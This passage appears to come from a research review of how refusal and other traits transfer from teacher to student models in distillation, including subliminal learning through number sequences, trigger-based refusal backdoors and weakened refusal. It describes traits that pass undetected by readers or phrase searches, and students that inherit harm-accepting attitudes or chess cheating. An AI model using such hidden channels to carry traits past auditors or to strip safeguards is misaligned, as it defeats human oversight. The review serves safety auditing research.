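Their results suggest that the teacher's template mattered as much as the student's, although they identify the student's as the main cause. When the Gemma student used the chat template, it answered 18.3% of SORRY-Bench requests if its teacher had read plain text and 51.4% if its teacher had also used the chat template.

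The teachers may also have become less likely to refuse, because Budathoki and colleagues appear to have fine-tuned them before distillation. In a separate test, fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B in the chat template raised the share of SORRY-Bench requests it answered from 12.1% to 46.4%. A student that faithfully copied such a teacher would also refuse less often. But a student can lose its refusals without a teacher, since fine-tuning the smaller Gemma model directly in the chat template raised the share it answered to 53.2%, slightly more than distillation did.

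The students' hidden states changed as well. After chat-template distillation, the Gemma student's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to the original, compared with 0.99 after plain-text distillation. The researchers calculated these directions using harmless prompts from the same collection as the training data, so some of the change could reflect training on that kind of prompt.

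### When the training data include refusals

A student model can fail to refuse reliably even after training on many refusals. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven reasoning models as teachers. Six were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and models distilled from it share some refusal patterns. The researchers gave the teachers safety policies and had them write out their reasoning before responding to harmful and harmless prompts. They then trained six students, already instruction-tuned, on the text of the reasoning and responses, including refusals, but did not give them the policies.

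Larger teachers gave safer responses on the training prompts, but they did not always produce safer students. The students' answers also varied between samples. For many harmful prompts that a student answered unsafely in a single sample, at least five of eight samples were safe.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student's token probabilities with those of the same model before training. The probabilities tended to be closer on unsafe responses than on safe ones, and they conclude that the unsafe behavior came from the original model. Alternatively, training may have mostly changed how the students write refusals and safety reasoning, so that any response without them would look more like the original model's. Under either explanation, the teacher's text could have contained the right lesson without the student fully learning it.

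Training on refusals can make a student less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, took three students that already had safety training and trained them on the text of o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of prompts. After distillation, the share of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. The change for Llama 3 8B was not statistically significant.

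A judge model classified 57% of o1-mini's training responses as simple refusals and 33% as more nuanced responses close to harmful subjects. Removing the nuanced responses reduced the damage and made two of the students safer than before distillation. The effect of a teacher's responses to harmful prompts may therefore depend on how clearly it refuses.

### Attitudes to harm in ordinary answers

Ordinary answers can carry some information about how a teacher treats harm. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B that differed in how readily they accepted a risk to people to achieve a goal. They had both versions answer the same science and reasoning questions and kept only the correct answers. The training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The students were instruction-tuned models from different developers or generations and learned from the text alone.

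Tang and Yen then gave the students workplace scenarios in which they had to choose between an operational goal and avoiding harm to people. The table shows how often the teachers and two of the students avoided the harm.

| Model | Harm-accepting version or its student | Harm-avoiding version or its student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (teacher) | 24.9% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 51.5% |

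Since both groups of students trained on correct answers to the same questions, the difference must come from how the two teachers wrote them. The teachers' most likely next tokens differed at about 2% of token positions. Excluding these positions from training reduced the gap between the two groups of students by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen2.5. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, where the two groups of Granite students differed little.

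Students can pick up the same tendency from a teacher's probabilities alone, without any text from the teacher. In a second experiment, students wrote their own answers to ordinary questions and the teacher only scored them. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios after training with the harm-accepting teacher's scores, compared with 35.8% for the harm-avoiding teacher's. For Granite, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%.

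Refusal tests showed no consistent difference between the two groups of students. Tang and Yen take this as evidence that the transfer doesn't extend evenly to all kinds of safety behavior. But the harm-accepting teacher answered 5.5% of HarmBench requests and the harm-avoiding teacher 5.0%, so there was almost no difference in refusal for the students to learn.

### Why benign prompts can miss refusal

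A teacher rarely refuses benign prompts. Suppose one teacher refuses ordinary questions about history and cooking with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and another with a probability of 1 in a million. On harmful requests, the first nearly always refuses and the second nearly always answers. A set of 10,000 ordinary answers would contain, on average, 0.1 refusals if it came from the first teacher and 0.01 if it came from the second, so a student trained on either set would probably have no refusals to learn from.

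Logits would show the difference between the teachers, but the student might still not learn it. Suppose a refusal opener has a probability of 0.00001 in the teacher and 0.000001 in the student. At a temperature of 1, this tenfold error adds only about 0.00001 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the student gave a common word a probability of 0.5 when the teacher gave it 0.6, that error would add about 0.02, more than a thousand times as much, so training would mostly correct the common word's probability.

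A teacher's full output distribution includes its responses to harmful requests, where refusals are common. A student trained only on benign answers never trains on those responses, so if it stops refusing, that doesn't show that the teacher's distribution lacks the disposition to refuse. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) suggests checking whether a student has kept its teacher's safety behavior with prompts near the boundary between safe and unsafe requests, rather than ordinary prompts.

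The same problem can affect other kinds of refusal. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher's hidden states so that it refused nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless instructions. The distilled student learned from the teacher's safety behavior but did not refuse harmless instructions excessively. Testing only the student would not have revealed how often the teacher refused them.

Prompt coverage can't explain every result. Zhang and colleagues' students became less safe even though they were trained on thousands of refusals of harmful requests. Tang and Yen's students also learned an attitude to harm from answers unrelated to it.

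### Text and logits compared on the same prompts

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, made the most direct comparison. They trained teachers to refuse almost any request that contained a chosen trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. They then trained students on the teachers' outputs for 3,000 ordinary questions, with no examples of the triggered refusals. One group learned from the text of the teachers' answers, and the other learned to match the teachers' 1,000 highest logits at each position.

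The table shows how often students refused requests containing the most effective trigger, a combination of three common words.

| Student | Before distillation | After text distillation | After logit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Averaged over all four triggers, students refused 2.2% of triggered requests before distillation, 1.3% after text distillation, and 31.0% after logit distillation. The teacher's logits on ordinary questions therefore carried information about the refusal that students could learn from, even though those questions did not call for refusing. One text answer to each question was not enough to teach students the refusal.

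Prompt coverage probably still mattered. The words in the most effective trigger were common in the training questions, so the teachers' refusal probabilities may have risen slightly whenever a question contained one of them. The other triggers were a made-up word and two five-digit numbers. The highest refusal rate for these triggers after logit distillation on the same questions was 46.0%.

The students learned to refuse without memorising the teachers' wording. Each teacher used one fixed sentence for its triggered refusals, and no student reproduced it exactly. A search for that sentence would have found no transfer, even in the Gemma-4B student that refused 85.5% of triggered requests.

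Most of these results come from a single training run, and a refusal tied to a few words may be easier to learn than one that depends on judging harm. The evidence for logit distillation is also weaker for ordinary safety training. Zhang and colleagues describe another study in which it damaged students' safety more than text distillation did. Both findings could be correct if matching logits changes a student more than training on text does, whether or not the change makes it refuse more.

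The students Mansurov and colleagues trained also had far more information than an API provides. An API that returns only the 20 most likely tokens would often leave out a refusal opener's probability on an ordinary question. Whether a student could still learn to refuse from such limited data is untested.

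## What a teacher's outputs transmit beyond their content

Tang and Yen's student models picked up an attitude to harm from correct answers to science questions, though a careful reader might have noticed some difference in the wording of those answers. Other researchers have trained student models on lists of numbers, which give a reader almost nothing to interpret, and some of these models also acquired their teacher's traits. Researchers call this subliminal learning. If it applies to refusal, a model's ordinary outputs could carry information about its refusals that no reader or phrase search would find.

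### Learning a preference from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, break the design into four steps:

1. Give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
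2. Collect its responses to unrelated prompts, such as requests to continue a sequence of numbers.
3. Train a student on those prompts and responses.
4. Ask the student questions that relate to the trait, such as what its favourite animal is.

Before training the student, the researchers keep only the responses that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers. The student usually starts from the same model as the teacher, but it never receives the instruction about cats.

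Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher that preferred wolves. With the model's default instructions and the best training setting they tried, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%. When Cloud and colleagues asked language models to inspect this kind of data, the models could not identify the teacher's preferred animal.

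Cloud and colleagues also found that students could inherit misaligned behavior. However, Nature Asia reports that the researchers considered most of the traits they chose, such as favourite animals and trees, too simple to show how more complex traits would transfer.

### Why a shared starting point matters

In the original experiments, preferences passed between copies of the same model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues explain this with an argument about how training changes a model's weights:

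1. The teacher and student start with the same weights. Training the teacher on the trait moves its weights a small distance in some direction.
2. This also slightly changes the teacher's outputs on unrelated prompts, because the model uses the same weights for them.
3. The student trains to reproduce those changed outputs. Since it started with the same weights, its own weights tend to move in the teacher's direction.
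4. The student therefore acquires part of the trait.

For one small training step, the argument takes a few lines of algebra. Let $\Delta_T$ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let $J$ be a matrix that describes how the outputs on unrelated prompts respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs on those prompts change by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is $\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The dot product of the two changes is then:

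$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta \, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step never takes it away from the teacher's direction.

Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its refusal score on a harmful prompt is $2a + b$, and its score for some word on an ordinary prompt is $a + 3b$. Training lowers the teacher's refusal score, and the student then learns to match the teacher's word score on the ordinary prompt.

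| | Change in $a$ | Change in $b$ | Change in refusal score | Change in score on ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Student | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

The student now matches the teacher exactly on the ordinary prompt. Its refusal score has fallen half as much as the teacher's, although it never trained on a harmful prompt. In a different base model, the refusal score might be $2a - b$, and the same changes to the student's weights would raise that score by 0.05. Even with a shared base model, nothing would transfer if the teacher's training left its outputs on the ordinary prompts unchanged.

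The algebra covers only one training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the same tendency lasts through a whole training run. Their teacher was a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It still identified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

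At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's update with the update that would have improved its digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but they agreed slightly on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the part the two updates shared, the student's accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student matched the teacher's three extra outputs about as well as before.

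A shared base model greatly helps a trait pass from teacher to student, but it isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, taught small models to favour an animal and then trained students on numbers those models generated. They varied how much of the teacher's training history each student shared. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the typical rise in probability among those students.

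| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither initial weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the 14% in the last row is well above what chance would produce, but most of those students showed no clear effect.

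Researchers also disagree about which training methods allow the transfer. Most use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was weak when this added set was very small or very large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also tended to disappear when the student's default instructions changed between training and testing. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

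Later results contradict that conclusion and show that LoRA is not required. Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a small Pythia model after training all its weights. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, also observed it after training all the weights of four larger models, including Llama and Phi, when they gave the teacher its trait by changing its hidden states instead of its instructions. However, a researcher who chooses the wrong settings could easily miss the effect.

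### How much weakened refusal transfers

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested whether weakened refusal passes from teacher to student. They weakened refusal inside two teachers, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to five different degrees. The normal and weakened teachers answered the same 1,000 benign prompts. The researchers removed prompts that led to repetitive or broken answers, then trained students on the remaining answers. Each student was the same model as its teacher, and the students of the normal teachers served as controls.

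GPT-4.1 then judged the responses of every teacher and student to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. König and colleagues define the transfer ratio as the rise in the student's rate of unsafe responses divided by the rise in the teacher's:

$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{weakened}} - S_{\text{normal}}}{T_{\text{weakened}} - T_{\text{normal}}}$$

Here $T$ is a teacher's percentage of unsafe responses and $S$ is the percentage for the student trained on its answers. A ratio of 0 means nothing transferred, and 1 means the student changed as much as the teacher. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher gave 92% unsafe responses, up from 4%. Its student gave 60%, and the control student gave 6%. The ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61.

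| Refusal in the teacher | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Ratio | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 2% | | 4% | 6% | |
| Weakened, level 2 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Weakened, level 3 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Weakened, level 4 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Weakened, level 5 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

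The table omits the mildest level, where the teachers barely changed and the ratio means little.

At the stronger levels, the difference between the treated and control students is too large to be sampling error. At level 4, the 95% confidence interval is 17.5% to 34.3% for the Llama-2 student and 0.6% to 7.0% for its control. Both students trained on answers to the same benign prompts, so the difference must have come from the answers.

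The Qwen2.5 student seems to have changed more gradually than the Llama-2 student, to which almost nothing transferred until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals. König and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's safety training resists the change up to a threshold. They argue that the mildly weakened teachers' answers must have contained a usable signal, because Qwen2.5 students changed at the same levels. But at level 2, the Qwen2.5 student gave only six more unsafe responses than its control, which could easily be chance. The evidence for a threshold is better at level 3, where 5% of the Llama-2 student's responses were unsafe, compared with 25% of the Qwen2.5 student's.

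Llama models may also be less prone to subliminal learning in general. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained several models on numbers generated by teachers that preferred various animals. The average probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by 9.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8 points for Llama-3-8B.

The main gap in the refusal experiment is that it has no control for arbitrary damage to the teacher. The control students account for the loss of refusal that training on harmless answers can cause, but not for the effect of training on text from a model whose internals have been altered. König and colleagues say that future work should alter the teacher in random ways and check whether its students still lose their refusals.

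Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, included this kind of control in an experiment on cheating at chess. They altered a teacher internally so that it tried to cheat in almost every game, then trained students on its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers with random alterations of the same strength tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games. Arbitrary damage therefore didn't explain the increase in cheating, but it might still explain part of the loss of refusal, because refusal is easier to disrupt.

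The other gaps make the size of the effect uncertain. The experiment used 100 test prompts, one judge model and one student for each setting, so a ratio could change noticeably in a repeat. GPT-4.1 marked 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's outputs as degenerate at level 5 and 1% at level 4, so König and colleagues consider the level 4 ratio of 0.25 more reliable than the level 5 ratio of 0.32. They found no degenerate outputs from the Qwen2.5 teacher.

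The transfer may not have been subliminal in the strict sense either. Answers to benign prompts contain much more than numbers do, and a teacher with weakened refusal might give fewer warnings or agree more readily. Llama 2 also refuses some harmless prompts, so the normal teacher could have refused some that the weakened teacher answered. A careful reader might have noticed these differences, and a student could have learned from them in the ordinary way.

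### Text and probabilities as carriers of a trait

König and colleagues' students learned from text alone. To compare text with probabilities, Dubiński and colleagues gave a teacher a skill that no student could already have. They created a small neural network with random weights, which turned any four whole numbers into four others, and trained Qwen3.6-35B on 50,000 examples until it could predict the network's outputs. The teacher then continued 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary instructions. The researchers removed digits and words related to the task.

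One student learned from the text, and another learned to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. Their training was otherwise the same. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the correct outputs that a model's predictions explain. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average output scores 0.

| Model | $R^2$ on new inputs |
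|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 |
| Student trained on the top 32 probabilities | 0.38 |
| Best linear formula, for comparison | 0.27 |
| Student trained on text | 0.00 |

The student trained on probabilities learned part of an arbitrary function that maps lists of words to four whole numbers. The original model replied with four whole numbers for only 0.1% of inputs. The student trained on text learned to do so every time, but its numbers were no better than guesses.

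Training on a teacher's text was enough to strengthen a skill the student already had. Dubiński and colleagues trained another teacher to count how often a letter appears in a list of words, which it did with 95.2% accuracy. A student trained on the text of that teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on the counting task. Safety-trained students can already refuse and comply, so changing their refusals may be more like strengthening an existing skill than learning a new function.

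Probabilities carry more per token because text contains only one random draw from them. The difference appears in the signal the student receives for each token's logit during training. For a student that gives token $i$ a probability of $q_i$ when the teacher gives it $p_i$, the two gradients are:

$$\text{from probabilities: } q_i - p_i \qquad\qquad \text{from text: } q_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y]$$

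The last term is 1 if the teacher wrote token $i$ and 0 otherwise. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.5. Training on probabilities pushes the token's logit up by an amount proportional to 0.1 every time. Training on text pushes it up by 0.5 when the teacher writes the token, which happens 60% of the time, and down by 0.5 when it doesn't. The average is also 0.1, but the student needs about 100 examples to reduce the noise in that average to half the signal. If the teacher's probability were 0.51, the student would need about 10,000.

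Text carries the same signal on average as the probabilities, so more text can make up for the missing probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students that learned from the top 32 probabilities on 90,000 number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. A student that learned from text used 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many, and reached 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. The comparison is only approximate because the text came from a different kind of teacher. Refusal also depends on the prompt, so this result is more relevant to refusal than results about a constant preference for owls.

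In some models, the signal in the text seems to be simply how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers, keeping only how often the teacher had begun a response with each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. The teacher's preference for certain numbers appears only in counts over thousands of responses, so someone reading a few sequences would see nothing unusual.

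A student may not need many probabilities at each position. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and trained them on the teacher's most likely next tokens. A preference for bears transferred best with between 5 and 30 tokens per position, and less well with the full vocabulary of 50,304. Much of the signal came from animal names among the teacher's likely tokens. With ten tokens per position, excluding those names greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it.

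Some APIs return 20 log-probabilities, a number within this range. These log-probabilities might be enough to transfer a tendency to refuse if refusal openers or related words appear among them often enough.

### Whether a single vector explains the transfer

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation than the argument about weights. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behavior. In this account, an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generates.

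They calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference that the instruction made to its hidden states:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \big[ h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) \big]$$

Here $X$ is a set of number prompts, $s_{\text{trait}}$ is the instruction with the trait, $s_{\text{neutral}}$ is a neutral instruction, and $h$ is the hidden state. Removing this vector while the teacher generated its numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. Adding the vector without any instruction produced numbers that transmitted the preference.

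The student's hidden states also moved in a similar direction during training. Adding the student's vector to the original model made it favour the animal, and undoing the change along that vector removed more than half of the student's preference. Morgulis and Hewitt found further support when they kept a model's weights fixed and searched for the single vector that best reproduced a teacher's number sequences. The vector they found was very similar to the one they had added to the teacher.

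The account also offers a reason why traits rarely pass between different models. A vector for loving cats has the side effect of changing which numbers a model writes, and that change is specific to the model. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's vectors to OLMo, the model became worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written with the same traits.

Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector explains everything, and *Beyond Owls* gives stronger evidence that it can't. Dubiński and colleagues used labelled examples to find the best single vector for each of their two skills, then compared it with the students.

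| Test | Original model with best vector | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, $R^2$ on whole numbers | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Random network, $R^2$ on values between whole numbers | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Letter counting, counts from 0 to 10 | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Letter counting, counts from 11 to 15 | 0.0% | 11.1% |

For the random network, the vector did as well as the student on the kind of input it had been fitted to but much worse on other inputs, so the students had learned something more general than a single vector at one layer. Blank and colleagues also found that how well each animal's vector worked predicted whether the preference for that animal would transfer. Tang and colleagues raise another objection, that they could not detect this relationship in their own models after accounting for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal.

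The vector account may fit refusal better than letter counting, because Arditi and colleagues found that changing hidden states along a single direction can switch refusal on or off. If traits controlled by a single direction are the easiest to transmit, refusal should be a good candidate. It would also be more likely to transfer to a student with the same base model as the teacher, because their refusal directions would be similar.

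### When the student fails to learn what the outputs contain

Hu, Koyejo and Potts show that, in theory, a teacher's text identifies the hidden instruction that produced it. Suppose the teacher wrote its responses under an instruction $s^*$, and an observer tries to predict them by giving the original model some other instruction $s$. The observer's average error is:

$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

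The first term measures how unpredictable the teacher's responses are, and it doesn't depend on $s$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the response distributions under the true instruction and under $s$. It is zero when $s$ is the true instruction and, under mild conditions, positive otherwise. With unlimited text, the observer could in principle find the true instruction by trying every candidate.

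That search is impossible in practice, so Hu, Koyejo and Potts developed an approximate method. They tested it on numbers generated by Qwen2.5-7B teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 runs, the instruction they recovered named the right animal. For example, one described an assistant with a profound love for cats.

The method also worked on numbers from Llama 3 teachers, even though Llama 3 students trained on those numbers in the usual way hardly changed. The students did acquire the preference when the researchers trained only the students' embedding matrix, which converts each input token into a vector. The teachers' numbers therefore contained information about the preference that the usual training method did not use.

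Similarly, the Llama-2 students that kept refusing at the milder settings may have trained on answers that contained clear signs of weakened refusal. The student that learned nothing about the random network from text may also have trained on text that contained clear signs of that network. However, the method of Hu, Koyejo and Potts requires the teacher's original weights, and it was much less reliable when the trait came from changing the teacher's hidden states rather than from an instruction. They didn't use it to look for changes in refusal.

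### Models with matching outputs and different internals

Subliminal learning suggests that outputs can contain more than their content implies. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found the opposite, that two models with nearly the same outputs differed in a way the outputs didn't reveal. They studied unlearning, which means training a model to lose a skill or some knowledge. Existing methods tend to hide a skill without removing it, so a little further training brings it back.

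The researchers trained a small model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on English alone. The second model had never learned Korean. They then trained two students to match its next-token probabilities on both languages:

- The first student started from the weights of the model that knew Korean.
- The second student started from random weights.

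Both students came to match the English-only model almost perfectly, so the first student behaved as if it had never learned Korean. The researchers then trained both students and the English-only model on Korean text. The student that had known Korean relearned it much faster than the other two models, which progressed at similar speeds. The same happened with models that had learned multiplication and division and then matched a model that knew only addition and subtraction.

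In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning methods to suppress the skill, then trained a student with random weights on the suppressed model's outputs. The student learned what the model still did and was much slower to relearn the suppressed skill. They also started students from the suppressed model's weights after shrinking them and adding random noise. The more they disturbed the weights before distillation, the more slowly the skill returned.

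The first student's outputs matched the English-only model's closely but not exactly, so an observer with full logits might still find traces of Korean in the very small differences. Lee and colleagues didn't look for such traces. A top-20 list or a sample of text would be even less likely to reveal them.

### How starting weights decide what a student keeps

These results are compatible because many different sets of weights can produce the same outputs on the training prompts, and training usually finds one close to where the student started. In the two-weight example, the student could have matched the teacher on the ordinary prompt by changing $a$ by 0.1 and $b$ by −0.2, which would have left its refusal score unchanged. It didn't, because a training step on that prompt changes the two weights in a fixed ratio. Kitkana and Arora forced their student into the other kind of solution by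 removing part of each update, and it matched the three extra outputs without learning to recognise digits.

The result of distillation therefore depends on what the student brings to it:

| Student's starting weights | What the teacher's outputs were like | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model as the teacher | Unrelated to a trait that the teacher showed on other prompts | The student often acquired part of the trait |
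| Random | From a model with a suppressed skill | The student mostly left the skill behind |
| A model that already had the skill | From a model that had never learned the skill | The student hid the skill and relearned it quickly |

A student that starts from the teacher's base model already has the internal features that the teacher's training changed, so small differences in outputs can be enough to change them in the same way. A student with random weights has to learn everything from the outputs, which provide little training signal for a skill the teacher never uses. The teachers also differ, because those in subliminal learning express their trait when a prompt calls for it, while Lee and colleagues' teachers had almost stopped using the skill.

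To answer question (b), how a model would behave on other prompts or after further training, an observer needs more than the outputs. Someone with the model's base weights can train a copy of them on the model's ordinary answers and test whether the copy refuses differently from a suitable control. The ratios König and colleagues measured suggest that this test could reveal a large loss of refusal but might miss a moderate one. An outside auditor of a closed model usually doesn't have those weights, and would probably learn much less by training a different model on the same answers.

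Predicting how further training will affect refusals is even harder. Two models could refuse the same harmful requests with the same probabilities, yet one might stop refusing after a few hundred harmless training examples and the other after many thousands. Lee and colleagues measured how fast models relearned skills such as Korean and multiplication, so their results make this plausible but don't establish it. A model that refuses a request may still have the knowledge to answer it, so losing a refusal could require a much smaller internal change than regaining a lost skill. To test whether refusals disappear at different rates, researchers could train students with different starting weights until their refusal probabilities match, then train them on the same harmless data and measure how quickly each one's refusals decline.
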